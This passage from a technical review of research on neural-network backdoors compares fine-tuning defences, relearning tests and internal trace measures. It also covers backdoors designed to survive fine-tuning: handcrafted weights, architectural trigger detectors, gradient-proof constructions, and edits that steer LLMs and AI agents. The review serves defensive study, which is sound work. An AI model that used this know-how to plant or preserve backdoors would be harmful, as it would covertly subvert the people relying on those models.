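*InstantForget* (2026) warns that a defence can bring the success rate to zero by ruining accuracy on the target class. FST might do this because it deliberately moves w away from the attacker's column for B, but Min and colleagues report only accuracy averaged over all classes. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and overall accuracy fell by one point, so accuracy on class B can have fallen by about ten points at most, unless other classes improved. On Tiny ImageNet, overall accuracy fell by 5.5 points and each of the 200 classes contributes only half a point, so the network could have stopped recognising the target class altogether.

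### Natural gradient fine-tuning

Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning*, argue that training one layer is enough if the defender replaces ordinary gradient descent. Their method, NGF, trains only the last layer and updates it by

w ← w − η F⁻¹ ∇L.

L is the clean loss plus a penalty described below, and η is the learning rate. F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the network's predictions are to each weight and each pair of weights. For n clean images,

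F = (1/n) Σ_i g_i g_iᵀ,

where g_i is the gradient, with respect to w, of the log-probability that the network gives to image i's true label. Ordinary gradient descent limits how far the weights move in a step. Dividing by F instead limits how far the predictions move, so a weight that hardly affects clean predictions can change a lot.

This matters for a backdoor that relies on a feature clean images barely use. Suppose the feature is 100 times weaker on clean images than an ordinary feature. The gradient for its weight is then about 100 times smaller, and ordinary training hardly changes it. But the matching entry on the diagonal of F is about 10,000 times smaller, because F contains squared gradients. If we ignore the other entries, dividing one by the other gives a step 100 times larger than for an ordinary weight. (A feature that is exactly zero on every clean image still gets no gradient,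 and F then has no inverse unless the implementation adds a small constant to it.)

To protect clean accuracy, NGF penalizes changes to each weight in proportion to its initial diagonal entry in F. This limits changes to the weights that matter for clean images and lets the others change more freely.

Karim and colleagues tested several kinds of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 networks with a 10% poisoning rate, using about 1% of the clean data:

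| What they trained | BadNets | Blended | Input-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Whole model | 4.9% | 4.8% | 4.7% |
| Feature extractor only | 5.0% | 4.9% | 5.1% |
| Classifier only, ordinary gradient descent | 98.3% | 97.3% | 93.6% |
| Classifier only, ordinary gradient descent, 2,500 epochs | 82.3% | 7.1% | 57.1% |
| Classifier only, NGF | 1.9% | 0.4% | 1.2% |

NGF also kept more clean accuracy than whole-model fine-tuning, 88.3% against 85.9% for the BadNets network, although that network had started at 93.0%.

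Their explanation is that backdoored networks sit in sharp minima, where the clean loss curves steeply, and that moving to a flatter minimum removes the backdoor. Ordinary classifier-only training reduced the BadNets network's largest curvature only from 574 to 556, while NGF reduced it to 2.8. They think ordinary gradient descent gets trapped in bad local minima when it can train only one layer.

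When φ is frozen, the loss for a single linear layer is convex, so training can't get stuck in a bad local minimum. It can still be extremely slow, and the 2,500-epoch run is consistent with this, since it eventually removed most of the Blended backdoor and weakened the others.

### Do the two papers conflict?

The papers mostly agree on whether retraining one layer can suffice. Karim and colleagues used poisoning rates of 10% or more on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, and Min and colleagues also found classifier-only training sufficient at those rates. The lowest rate in the NGF paper is 5%, on Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet. But 5% of ImageNet is about 64,000 images, roughly 50 times as many as an average class contains, so even that rate may be enough to make the network treat triggered images as a separate group.

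The two papers do disagree about ordinary gradient descent. At a 10% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, it reduced attack success rates to below 5% in one paper and left them above 93% in the other. The most likely reason is the learning rate. Karim and colleagues used 0.01 for the classifier, while Min and colleagues used rates 30 to 70 times higher.

In Min and colleagues' own tests at low poisoning rates, NGF left an average attack success rate of 19.5% in the eight CIFAR-10 settings where ordinary classifier-only training left 90.9%. It did poorly only against the label-consistent attack, which still succeeded more than half the time. If NGF changed only the last layer, a linear classifier could separate most triggered images from the target class, and the features were less entangled than the t-SNE plot suggests. Min and colleagues ran the published NGF code but don't report which layers it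 changed, so this remains uncertain.

NGF was also much less effective on Tiny ImageNet in their tests. At a 5% poisoning rate, it left the Blended attack with a success rate of 87.0%, compared with 1.6% in the original paper. The two papers used different networks, one a Swin Transformer and the other a ResNet-34.

Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues, who proposed NGF, have since moved away from training one layer. In *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024), they either train the whole network with a penalty on sharpness or use a faster version that adjusts a few numbers in every layer. The faster version splits each weight matrix into directions and their strengths (singular values), then trains only the strengths. For one convolutional layer, this means training 256 numbers instead of 819,200.

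The poisoning rates are again 10% and 5%, so this paper doesn't test the low-rate problem either. Both papers test 13 of the same attacks on CIFAR-10, and for nine of them the success rate after treatment is identical to two decimal places, although the methods train different weights. So many matches would be very unlikely in separate experiments, so the later results add little independent support.

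### Starting again with a random classifier

Neither side's main comparison includes the obvious alternative of re-initialising w and training it with φ frozen. Qin, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning*. In federated learning, many users (clients) train a shared model on their own data. Each client keeps its data private and sends only its weight changes to a server, which averages them.

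One of the 100 clients was the attacker, and half of its images were poisoned. That came to 275 images out of 50,000, a poisoning rate of 0.55%. After training, Qin and colleagues retrained each client's classifier for ten epochs, starting either from its existing weights or from random ones:

| Network | Attack | Before | Existing classifier retrained | Random classifier retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
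| ResNet-18 | BadNets | 89.2% | 90.1% | 39.3% |
| ResNet-18 | Blended | 97.5% | 97.4% | 47.2% |
| Small convolutional network | BadNets | 76.5% | 71.0% | 6.4% |
| Small convolutional network | Blended | 76.7% | 77.1% | 13.8% |

Ten epochs at a learning rate of 0.005 is very little training for a classifier that already fits its data, so the existing classifier probably stayed close to the attacker's weights, whereas re-initialising discarded them at once. The starting point shouldn't matter if training runs long enough, because the loss is convex.

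These results suggest that part of the backdoor was in w even at a low poisoning rate. The 39% to 47% left in ResNet-18 could come from triggered images that share features with the target class. Qin and colleagues also plotted features from the shared extractor of a related method, FedRep, in which each client keeps its own classifier throughout training. Most triggered images formed one cluster, so the extractor had learned the trigger, yet FedRep kept the success rate below 20% for Blended and below 10% for the other attacks.

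Some of the improvement may come from the clients' different mixtures of classes rather than from removing the backdoor. A client with few pictures of the target class would train a new classifier that rarely chose that class. Clean accuracy on the clients' own test data rose from 78% to 81% in ResNet-18, which fits this explanation. But it can't explain all of the improvement, because when Qin and colleagues gave every client the same mixture, FedRep still resisted the attacks better than methods that share the whole model.

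### Choosing layers in larger models

Work on larger models also finds that the choice of layers matters, but it doesn't single out the last layer as the one to retrain. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in LLaMA 3.2-3B, a 28-layer language model, and retrained different parts of it on the same data without the poison. The embedding layer turns words into lists of numbers, and the MLP layers are blocks of ordinary neurons that process those numbers.

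| Part retrained | Attack success rate | Share of the model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 0% |
| Embedding layer | 86.6% | 12% |
| MLP layers 7 to 27 | 49.3% | 49% |
| MLP layers 0 to 20 | 34.5% | 49% |
| All MLP layers | 26.8% | 66% |
| Whole model | 22.6% | 100% |

A phrase that wasn't a trigger produced the target label about 20% of the time, so retraining all the MLP layers removed most of the backdoor. Both partial runs retrained layers 7 to 20, so the difference in their results comes from retraining layers 0 to 6 instead of 21 to 27, and the earlier layers mattered more.

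However, this was more than fine-tuning. Sivapiromrat and colleagues first reset the chosen layers to their values from before the poisoning, and found that the model didn't recover properly without this step. A user who has only the backdoored model can't reset the layers this way. The reset may also have removed much of the backdoor before retraining began.

*Plato's Form* (2026) instead leaves the lowest layers alone and purifies those above a boundary that it detects in each model. It cites earlier studies that place language-model backdoors mainly in the intermediate layers.

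Finding which weight changes produce a backdoor may matter more than finding which layers hold it. Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025) found in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* that the weight changes behind a backdoor in CLIP were largely separate from those behind the model's normal abilities. They could remove the backdoor almost completely and keep 96% of clean accuracy on average, but only when they knew the attack. Apparently, a network can mix triggered and clean images in its features while keeping the two behaviours fairly separate in its weights.

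*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) applies a similar idea without needing the trigger. Its method fine-tunes a copy of the model for eight steps on 64 clean examples, uses the copy as a reference to find directions in the weights that the backdoor has taken over, and removes them. It changes only the adapter, a small part of the model. In the same tests, plain fine-tuning on clean data left five of six attacks with success rates above 83% on image captioning with LLaVA. On questions about images with Qwen3-VL, it cut the Blended attack's success rate to 0.2%, but the model's score on clean inputs fell from 83.6 to 8.7.

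## Whether a backdoor that no longer fires has been removed

Most of the success rates so far come from testing a treated network with the attacker's original trigger. A low rate shows that this trigger rarely works any more, but the network may still hold most of what it learned from the poisoned images. Some researchers think defences usually suppress backdoors without erasing them.

### Three standards of removal

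The easiest standard to meet is that the trigger no longer works. Xu and colleagues require an attack success rate below 5%. A ruined network could also meet that threshold, so they require image classifiers to keep their clean accuracy within 20 points of its original level. This requirement disqualified 48 runs of one pruning method, RNP, in which the backdoor had disappeared only because the network no longer worked.

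A harder standard is that the network doesn't relearn the backdoor much faster than a clean network would learn it. This matters to anyone who will train the network further on unchecked data, because a few poisoned examples could restore the backdoor. Someone who deploys the network without further training may not need to meet this standard.

The strictest standard requires that no trace of the backdoor remain in the network's weights or neuron activity. This is hard to test because two clean networks that start from different random weights also differ internally, so researchers have to choose which differences count as traces.

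There is also a formal definition, from Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*. (They are a different group from the Zhu and colleagues who proposed FT-SAM.) Removal is complete if

f_purified(x) = f_clean(x)

for every clean input and every triggered input x. This is stricter than a low success rate, since it also rules out sending triggered images to some other wrong class. But it covers outputs only. Two networks can give the same outputs with different weights, so a network could satisfy the definition and still relearn its backdoor quickly.

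### How fast a purified network relearns

In an early relearning test in 2022, Sha and colleagues took CIFAR-10 networks from which various defences had removed the BadNets backdoor and retrained them on data with the same trigger, using the original attack's settings. With 10% of the data poisoned, the attack's success rate on a fine-tuned network rose from 7.3% back to 93.5% within two epochs, while a clean network took seven epochs to reach a similar rate. With 1% poisoned, the treated networks needed three to six epochs and the clean network needed 15.

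The defences differed more at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. After three epochs, the attack succeeded 76.3% of the time on a network treated with ABL, which identifies examples that are probably poisoned and makes the network unlearn them. It succeeded only 2.3% of the time on a network treated with super-fine-tuning. Large learning rates may therefore erase more of a backdoor than some other defences, although super-fine-tuned networks still learned the backdoor faster than clean ones at the higher poisoning rates.

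These tests used up to 5,000 poisoned images. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) retrained purified models for five epochs on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, of which only one to ten carried the trigger and the attacker's label. The defences they tested included feature shift tuning, which largely the same group had proposed a year earlier.

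Relearning restored almost all the backdoors. Across the test settings, the attack success rate after relearning averaged about 82% for pruned models and about 85% for models treated with feature shift tuning. The table gives the rates after relearning for ResNet-18 networks with an original poisoning rate of 5%. Every rate in the table was below 5% before relearning.

| Network | BadNets | Blended | SSBA | Label-consistent |
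|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.2% | 8.1% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Fine-tuned on the true trigger | 1.1% | 4.9% | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| Pruned | 100% | 54.9% | 82.7% | 97.9% |
| FT-SAM | 100% | 78.9% | 72.2% | 97.9% |
| Feature shift tuning | 100% | 99.9% | 85.5% | 90.4% |

After feature shift tuning, retraining on data that contained a single poisoned image restored the Blended attack's backdoor almost completely.

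The networks in the second row came from a defence that few real defenders could use, because it requires knowing the trigger. Min and colleagues added the trigger to a tenth of the fine-tuning images and kept the correct labels. The attack's average success rate was 1.34% after this fine-tuning and rose only to 2.22% after relearning, so a network that once had a backdoor doesn't necessarily relearn it quickly.

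There were a few exceptions among the ordinary defences. When the original poisoning rate was 1%, a pruned network relearned the Blended backdoor no better than a clean network did, with an attack success rate of 0.8% against the clean network's 2.8%. In DenseNet-161, a larger network, FT-SAM kept the label-consistent attack's success rate at 12.2%. But success rates before relearning were low in the other cases too, so they did not distinguish these exceptions.

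### Could any network learn this quickly?

Neural networks pick up backdoors easily, but that doesn't explain how fast the pruned networks relearned theirs. After the same retraining on the same number of poisoned images, BadNets reached 100% on the pruned networks and only 0.2% on the controls, which had never been backdoored.

The size of the gap depends on the number of poisoned images. Min and colleagues chose five BadNets images with the clean networks in mind, and they acknowledge that ten would have raised a clean network's success rate significantly. A figure such as "85% regained" therefore means little without a clean network's figure for comparison, because the test measures a head start over a clean network. Sha and colleagues found a head start with thousands of poisoned images too.

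The control doesn't rule out the possibility that pruning or fine-tuning makes a network learn any new rule quickly, whether or not it ever had a backdoor. To test this, researchers could put a clean network through the same defence before the relearning test, or teach a purified network a different trigger and compare the learning speeds. The networks fine-tuned on the true trigger are some evidence against this, since they had also been fine-tuned and stayed resistant.

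But those networks had also been trained directly to ignore the trigger. After relearning, the Blended attack succeeded 4.9% of the time on them, against 8.1% on the clean network. Their greater resistance may come partly from this training rather than from the complete loss of the old backdoor. Slow relearning is therefore good evidence that a backdoor will be hard to restore, but weaker evidence that it is completely gone.

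### Between the backdoored and purified weights

To find out why most purified models relearned so fast, Min and colleagues mixed their weights with those of the backdoored model:

W_t = (1 − t)W_0 + tW_1.

Here W_0 is the backdoored model and W_1 is the purified one, so t = 0.5 is halfway between them. Wei and colleagues had followed a similar line beyond the fine-tuned weights to see whether the backdoor would disappear. Min and colleagues looked at how far they had to move from W_1 back towards W_0 before the backdoor returned.

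With ordinary defences, the attack's success rate was back above 20% once t fell below 0.5. With fine-tuning on the true trigger, the backdoor stayed inactive until t fell below about 0.2, when the backdoored model made up more than 80% of the mixture. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed at any value of t.

Five epochs on 1,000 images can't move the weights very far, but that may be enough to reach a working backdoor if one is close by. Clean accuracy is about the same all along the line, so clean images do little to help a defence move the network further from the backdoor.

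Min and colleagues then designed a defence to test this explanation. Path-aware minimization, or PAM, moves the network a short way back towards the backdoored weights, calculates the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the weights it started from. It looks for the weights W that minimise

L(W + ρ(W_0 − W)/‖W_0 − W‖),

where ρ is the length of the backward step. FT-SAM works similarly, but its temporary step goes in whatever direction most increases the loss. In PAM, the step goes towards the backdoor, so the backdoor is more active when PAM calculates the gradient, and there is more for training to correct.

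The loss L can't come from clean images alone, since the backdoor causes no errors on those. So PAM also trains on images with an approximate trigger and the correct label. It gets this approximation from BTI, an existing method that tries to reconstruct the trigger from the backdoored network.

On ResNet-18 with a 5% poisoning rate, PAM reduced the average success rate to 2.24%, and relearning raised it only to 4.55%. Clean accuracy fell by about two points. For the Blended attack, Min and colleagues also varied the length of the step:

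| ρ | Clean accuracy | Success before relearning | Success after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.0% | 6.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.3 | 93.6% | 2.1% | 10.1% |
| 0.5 | 93.3% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 0.7 | 92.1% | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| 0.9 | 92.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

ρ = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5 have similar values in the first column of success rates, but after relearning, one network was nearly four times as vulnerable as the other.

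The approximate triggers alone don't explain PAM's results. When Min and colleagues combined the same triggers with sharpness-aware minimisation, all four backdoors returned to 92% or more. The direction of the step evidently matters. This result supports their explanation better than the interpolation does, because they changed the step's direction instead of only observing a pattern.

PAM did less well on Tiny ImageNet, where the average success rate rose from 1.6% to 7.5% after relearning and clean accuracy fell by about five points.

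### Why clean images may not be enough

A linear approximation suggests why a defender needs something that resembles the trigger. Suppose that the network's output changes in proportion to its weights:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ_0) + ∇f(x) · (θ − θ_0).

θ_0 stands for the weights before training, and ∇f(x) is the gradient of the output for input x, which the approximation treats as fixed. Let θ_c be the weights that clean training produces and θ_b the weights after the attacker has added a backdoor. To undo the attack completely, the defender has to reverse the change θ_b − θ_c. But a training step on an image x can only move the weights along ∇f(x).

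Zhu and colleagues conclude in their 2026 paper that complete removal needs training examples whose gradients are parallel to θ_b − θ_c, the change the attacker made to the weights. To protect clean accuracy, the gradients should also be perpendicular to θ_c − θ_0, the change that clean training made. Triggered images with correct labels should come close to meeting both conditions, but clean images won't if the backdoor and the clean task use mostly different directions. Fine-tuning on clean images can still stop the trigger from working by changing weights that clean and triggered images share, but much of the attacker's change remains.

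Like the formula for a single clean step, this approximation is of little use for understanding super-fine-tuning, which takes large steps. It also works less well for backdoors that share directions with the clean task, because a defender can't remove the backdoor without disturbing the clean task.

### A larger test in 2026

Zhu and colleagues repeated the relearning test in 2026 with ten attacks on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. They included Refool, with its fake reflections, and two attacks that keep every label correct, SIG and Narcissus. These are the average success rates over all ten:

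| Defence | Before relearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the true trigger | 0.4% | 10.0% |
| BI-BAU | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| PAM | 12.9% | 45.2% |
| ANP (pruning) | 17.1% | 51.4% |
| BTI | 25.5% | 68.3% |
| SAU | 10.8% | 77.7% |

SAU and BI-BAU are forms of adversarial training, which trains a network on images with small changes that cause it to make mistakes. BI-BAU, the group's own method, is meant to make those changes resemble the trigger, based on the argument about gradients. It lowered average clean accuracy by six points.

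Some of the averages combine attacks that returned through relearning with attacks that the defense had failed to suppress in the first place. ANP, for example, had left Narcissus with a success rate of 97.5% before relearning began. SAU is a clearer case because it had reduced the success rates of seven of the ten attacks to 10% or less, and relearning then raised all seven to at least 45%.

PAM did much worse than in its original paper. Relearning raised BadNets from 0% to 58.1%, while Min and colleagues had reported 3.9%. Zhu and colleagues argue that PAM depends on BTI's reconstructed triggers, which are poor when a backdoor shares features with the clean task. That is consistent with Refool's 82.5%, but BadNets' simple patch should be easy to reconstruct. The two groups' BadNets networks also had different clean accuracies before any defence (90% and 94%), so differences in training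 may have contributed, as they did when Xu and colleagues compared recipes for plain fine-tuning.

The best defence was also less effective against Refool. Networks fine-tuned on the true trigger relearned it to 70.8%, compared with an average of 3.3% for the other nine attacks. Reflections occur in ordinary photographs and vary from picture to picture, so perhaps correctly labelled examples of some reflections don't teach a network to ignore others. Any network may also learn to use reflections quickly, which would make relearning a poor test for this attack.

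The same thing happens in models that learn from images and captions. Using CleanCLIP, Zhu and colleagues partly removed a BadNets backdoor from a CLIP model, but relearning brought the attack's success rate back to 42.7%.

### Looking for the backdoor inside the network

Relearning shows that something is left but doesn't locate it. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, tried to measure the remainder directly with a number they call the backdoor existence coefficient. It compares a purified model with the backdoored model it came from and with a clean model:

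1. In each layer of the backdoored model, find the neurons whose output changes most when the trigger is added to an image.
2. Run the same triggered images through all three models and record the activity of the neurons in those positions. Then score how similar each model's activity is to the backdoored model's, using centred kernel alignment, a measure of whether two networks treat the same pairs of images as alike.
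3. Rescale the score so that the backdoored model gets 1 and the clean model gets 0, and average over the layers.

For one layer, the rescaled score is

(S_purified − S_clean) / (1 − S_clean),

where each S is a model's similarity to the backdoored model. If the clean model's similarity is 0.4 and the purified model's is 0.85, the score is 0.45/0.6, or 0.75.

Many purified models had high coefficients although their attack success rates were close to zero. Feature shift tuning left a particularly high coefficient, while SAU and FT-SAM left lower ones. Zhu, Liang and Wu suggest that feature shift tuning mainly disrupts the backdoor by re-initialising the last layers. If so, the earlier layers still detect the trigger, and relearning only has to reconnect them to the attacker's class. That would explain why one poisoned image was enough.

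However, the coefficient probably overstates how much of a backdoor is left. A purified model inherits its neurons from the backdoored model, so neurons in the same position usually have similar functions in both. In a separately trained clean model, the neurons in the chosen positions may have unrelated functions. A purified model could therefore look more like the backdoored model simply because it was made from it. Differences between defences are more informative, since all purified models inherit their neurons this way.

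Zhu, Liang and Wu also tested whether a small, deliberate change to the trigger could set off the backdoor again in a purified model. It often could, and in most cases the models with higher coefficients were more vulnerable. But small, well-chosen changes to an image can fool almost any classifier, so this needs a clean baseline even more than relearning does. These are the success rates when the attacker can see the model's weights:

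| Network and dataset | Clean models | Purified models |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.0% | 93.9% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.8% | 71.0% |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 53.3% | 67.1% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 68.8% | 85.2% |
| Average | 61.7% | 79.3% |

On CIFAR-10, then, only about nine points of the 93.9% can be due to what the backdoor left behind, and the rest is vulnerability that clean models share. The difference is larger on Tiny ImageNet, and purified models were more vulnerable in all four settings, so the altered triggers seem to exploit some remnant of the backdoor. When the attacker could only query the model, the averages were 41.4% for clean models and 53.4% for purified ones.

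Min and colleagues also reactivated backdoors by altering triggered images. Their method hardly worked on clean models, partly because they had designed it not to. An earlier version fooled clean models as well, so they took a network fine-tuned on the true trigger as a stand-in for a clean model and added a penalty for fooling it.

### Traces that don't predict relearning

If the existence coefficient measured what makes a backdoor easy to restore, models with lower coefficients should relearn more slowly. The 2026 results from Zhu and colleagues allow a rough check. For the WaNet attack, they report these figures:

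| Defence | Coefficient, rescaled | Success before relearning | Success after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | 0.585 | 0.6% | 6.9% |
| BTI | 0.219 | 8.0% | 97.7% |
| SAU | 0.177 | 1.8% | 96.1% |
| BI-BAU | 0.176 | 1.3% | 12.8% |

The SAU and BI-BAU models have almost the same coefficient, yet one relearned the backdoor nearly completely and the other hardly at all. The ANP model has by far the highest coefficient and relearned the least. This is only one attack, and the coefficients and success rates may come from different training runs, but one would expect a good measure of removal to show the opposite pattern.

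Because of the rescaling, Zhu and colleagues' figures can't be compared with those from 2024. They found that the original coefficient can be negative, when a purified model resembles the backdoored one even less than a clean model does, and they report using a sigmoid function to bring the values between 0 and 1. A plain sigmoid would put a clean model at 0.5 and could never exceed 0.73, but their results include 0.85, so they can't have used a plain sigmoid.

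It may be better to look for a backdoor in weight changes than in neuron activity. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* compares the weight changes from poisoned fine-tuning with those from clean fine-tuning. In LLaVA, most of the main directions of change were within 30 degrees of a clean direction, but for each of six attacks, one was more than 70 degrees away. Removing the directions that didn't match reduced the attack success rate to zero. Keeping only those directions from the fine-tuning left a backdoor that rarely worked, so they are necessary for the backdoor but not sufficient.

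The researchers measured how much of the squared weight change along these directions remained after each defence. At least 93% remained after fine-tuning on clean data and after the other standard defences. These include fine-pruning, which had cut the BadNets attack on image captioning to 0.6%. At most 17% remained after the researchers' method, which removes the directions by projection. This comparison favours their method because it measures the size of what the projection deletes.

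The relearning test is fairer. When the researchers retrained the treated models on poisoned examples, 50 examples were enough to restore a high success rate in the fine-pruned model, while the projected model relearned much more slowly. They compared the treated models with one another and with the untreated model, but not with a clean one, so we still don't know how close the projected model's relearning speed was to that of a model that had never been backdoored.

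## Backdoors designed to survive fine-tuning

Most of the backdoors in the experiments so far came from ordinary data poisoning, with no special protection against fine-tuning. But Gu and colleagues strengthened their backdoor neurons before the transfer to Swedish traffic signs, and Yao and colleagues designed latent backdoors for users who train only the last layers. An attacker who plans for fine-tuning has an advantage because fine-tuning starts from weights the attacker chose. Liu and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that such an attacker needs weights near a minimum of the clean loss that still contains the backdoor.

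They couldn't rule out that attackers would find such weights, but they argued that adding enough random noise before fine-tuning must erase any backdoor, because it amounts to starting again from a random network.

### Setting the weights by hand

An attacker can plant a backdoor without training, by editing a trained network's weights directly. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) did this with selected weights in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. To protect these backdoors from fine-tuning, they made the backdoor's neurons just before the last layer inactive on clean images.

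They then trained each network for five more epochs on clean images from the same task. The hand-set backdoors still worked on 88% to 100% of triggered images, and backdoors from ordinary poisoning worked on 82% to 100%. The hand-set backdoors did at most six points better, and in one CIFAR-10 network four points worse. Fine-tuning this mild hardly weakened any backdoor, so this test can't be used to tell how much the deliberate protection helps.

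Designing backdoors to survive fine-pruning also had mixed results. Fine-pruning removes the convolutional filters that are least active on clean images, so Hong and colleagues avoided those filters when they set backdoors by hand. After pruning that lowered clean accuracy by five percentage points, the hand-set backdoors succeeded 89% to 96% of the time on images of house numbers, compared with 69% to 80% for backdoors made by poisoning the training data. On CIFAR-10, the poisoned backdoors did better, succeeding 93% to 98% of the time, compared with 81% to 90% for the hand-set ones.

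Hong and colleagues write that fine-tuning will always remove a backdoor if it runs for long enough, because it is then essentially training from scratch. Their own design is a counterexample, at least in principle, because a fully dormant neuron keeps the attacker's weights during fine-tuning, whereas training from scratch begins with random ones. They also found that their backdoors remained more than 98% effective after random noise was added to the weights, but they didn't test Liu and colleagues' proposal to fine-tune after adding noise.

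Later work puts hand-set backdoors in language models. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) edits individual dormant neurons near the end of a released model to make an AI agent take actions the attacker chose.

### A backdoor in the architecture

In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) put hand-set backdoors through a harder test. They planted three kinds of backdoor in networks that classified German traffic signs, then fine-tuned the networks on about 3,000 Belgian signs from ten matching classes. The BadNets backdoor faded slowly and the hand-set one vanished after one epoch, but the third, which was part of the network's architecture, remained.

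The new task may explain why the hand-set backdoor did so much worse here than in the original paper. Belgian signs can activate neurons that were dormant on German ones, and learning them requires larger changes to the weights. The hand-set backdoors were also weaker copies of the originals. On CIFAR-10, the network with the best of 50 attempts still classified 19.6% of triggered images correctly, about twice the rate of random guessing, compared with 10.1% for BadNets.

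An architecture is the set of operations that a network performs and the connections between them. Training changes the weights inside the operations but never the operations themselves. Bober-Irizar and colleagues added a trigger detector, D, made entirely of fixed operations. It reads the original image, and its output goes straight to a late layer, so that the classifier layers receive

φ(x) + D(x)

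instead of φ(x). On a clean image D(x) is close to zero, so the network behaves and trains like an honest one. On an image with a small checkerboard in the corner, D(x) is large enough to swamp the features. Fine-tuning can't change D, because D has no weights. It could teach the classifier layers to cancel D's output, but clean images give it no reason to.

For the same reason, the backdoor survives when the user discards all the weights and retrains from scratch. Bober-Irizar and colleagues re-initialised their networks and trained them to recognise the faces of 12 celebrities. This removed the BadNets and hand-set backdoors, but the architectural one still reduced accuracy to chance on triggered images. One retrained network identified every triggered face as Will Smith. So the argument that enough noise must erase a backdoor applies only to backdoors stored in the weights.

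The attacker couldn't have chosen Will Smith, however, because the newly trained weights determine which class the swamped features resemble. This backdoor can therefore make a network misclassify an input, but the attacker can't pick the wrong class it outputs. Bober-Irizar and colleagues think a targeted version would need an architecture that treats the classes differently.

Training can also counteract a trigger detector that responds to clean images. If an ordinary white patch activates the detector, the network makes errors on clean images, and the classifier layers learn to compensate for the detector's effect. Bober-Irizar and colleagues used an automatic search to find backdoored architectures. Fine-tuning removed the backdoors within a few epochs, except those whose triggers had pixel values that real images can't contain.

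Inspecting the model is a better defence here than training it. The direct connection from the image to a late layer is visible in the model's code, and a user can remove the detector by loading the weights into a trusted copy of the standard architecture.

### A network that gradient descent cannot change

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that an attacker can make any network completely resistant to gradient descent. They call a network with weights w persistent for a loss ℓ if

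∇ℓ(w) = 0.

Gradient descent therefore never moves the weights of a persistent network. According to the theorem, every network N has a counterpart N′ that gives the same output for every input and is persistent for every loss. N′ has one extra layer and is about three times as large. If N contains a backdoor, so does N′, and no amount of fine-tuning will remove it from N′.

The proof puts three identical copies of N side by side and adds a final unit that takes a majority vote. This unit adds the three outputs and returns 1 if the total is at least 1.5. Changing one weight inside a copy can flip only that copy's vote. If all three copies output 1, a flipped vote lowers the total from 3 to 2, and the answer is still 1. If all three output 0, a flipped vote raises the total to 1, and the answer is still 0. The weights in the final unit can also change somewhat without changing the answer.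 Since a small change to any single weight leaves the output the same, the slope for every weight is zero, and so is the gradient, which is the list of those slopes.

This depends on threshold units, which output either 0 or 1. In a network built from them, a tiny change to a weight almost never changes the output, so the gradient is nearly always zero even without the three copies. People who train networks by gradient descent therefore use ReLU and other units with useful gradients. The theorem also covers only losses that depend on the network's outputs, so weight decay, which acts on the weights directly, could still change N′. A user would probably also notice that N′ can't learn the new task.

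A second argument in the paper is closer to ordinary practice. It concerns a backdoor that responds only to inputs with a valid digital signature, a code that nobody can forge without the attacker's secret key. The circuit that checks the signature runs alongside the original classifier and outputs zero on inputs without a valid signature. If the circuit ends in a ReLU or threshold unit, its weights get no gradient from clean data. Goldwasser and colleagues offer this argument as an intuition rather than a formal theorem.

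The circuit avoids two weaknesses of an ordinary dormant neuron. It reads the input directly, so fine-tuning the classifier can't alter what it receives, and cryptography makes it practically impossible for clean data to set it off. However, *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* points out that anyone who inspects the weights can easily find the circuit. The 2022 paper also describes backdoors that remain hidden from such inspection, but leaves open whether those can survive gradient descent.

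None of this applies directly to backdoors planted by data poisoning. An attacker who only poisons the training data doesn't control the weights that training produces, and so can't triplicate the network or insert a signature checker. The persistence theorem shows that some backdoored networks keep their backdoors however long they are fine-tuned, and the convex theorem shows that some always lose them, but BadNets and Blended networks don't meet the conditions of either theorem.

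### Hard to detect but sometimes easy to remove

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor by editing only the fully connected layers at the end of trained image classifiers. They proved that, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard for computers, no efficient method can tell the edited weights from the same weights with random noise added. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* objects that a noisy copy isn't a naturally trained network. The attack isn't specifically designed to survive fine-tuning.

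The defender trained the same fully connected layers for 20 epochs on 1% as many clean images as the original training set. The "no backdoor" column gives the trigger's success rate on an unedited network:

| Dataset | Network | No backdoor | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small convolutional | 0.3% | 99.5% | over 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 1.8% | 93.5% | 40.3% |
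| CIFAR-10 | Vision Transformer | 18.6% | 99.6% | over 99% |
| House numbers | Small convolutional | 28.6% | 75.5% | 71.1% |
| House numbers | ResNet-18 | 0.9% | 80.4% | 3.1% |
| House numbers | Vision Transformer | 0.4% | 95.5% | 63.6% |
| Traffic signs | Small convolutional | 11.6% | 75.0% | 4.9% |
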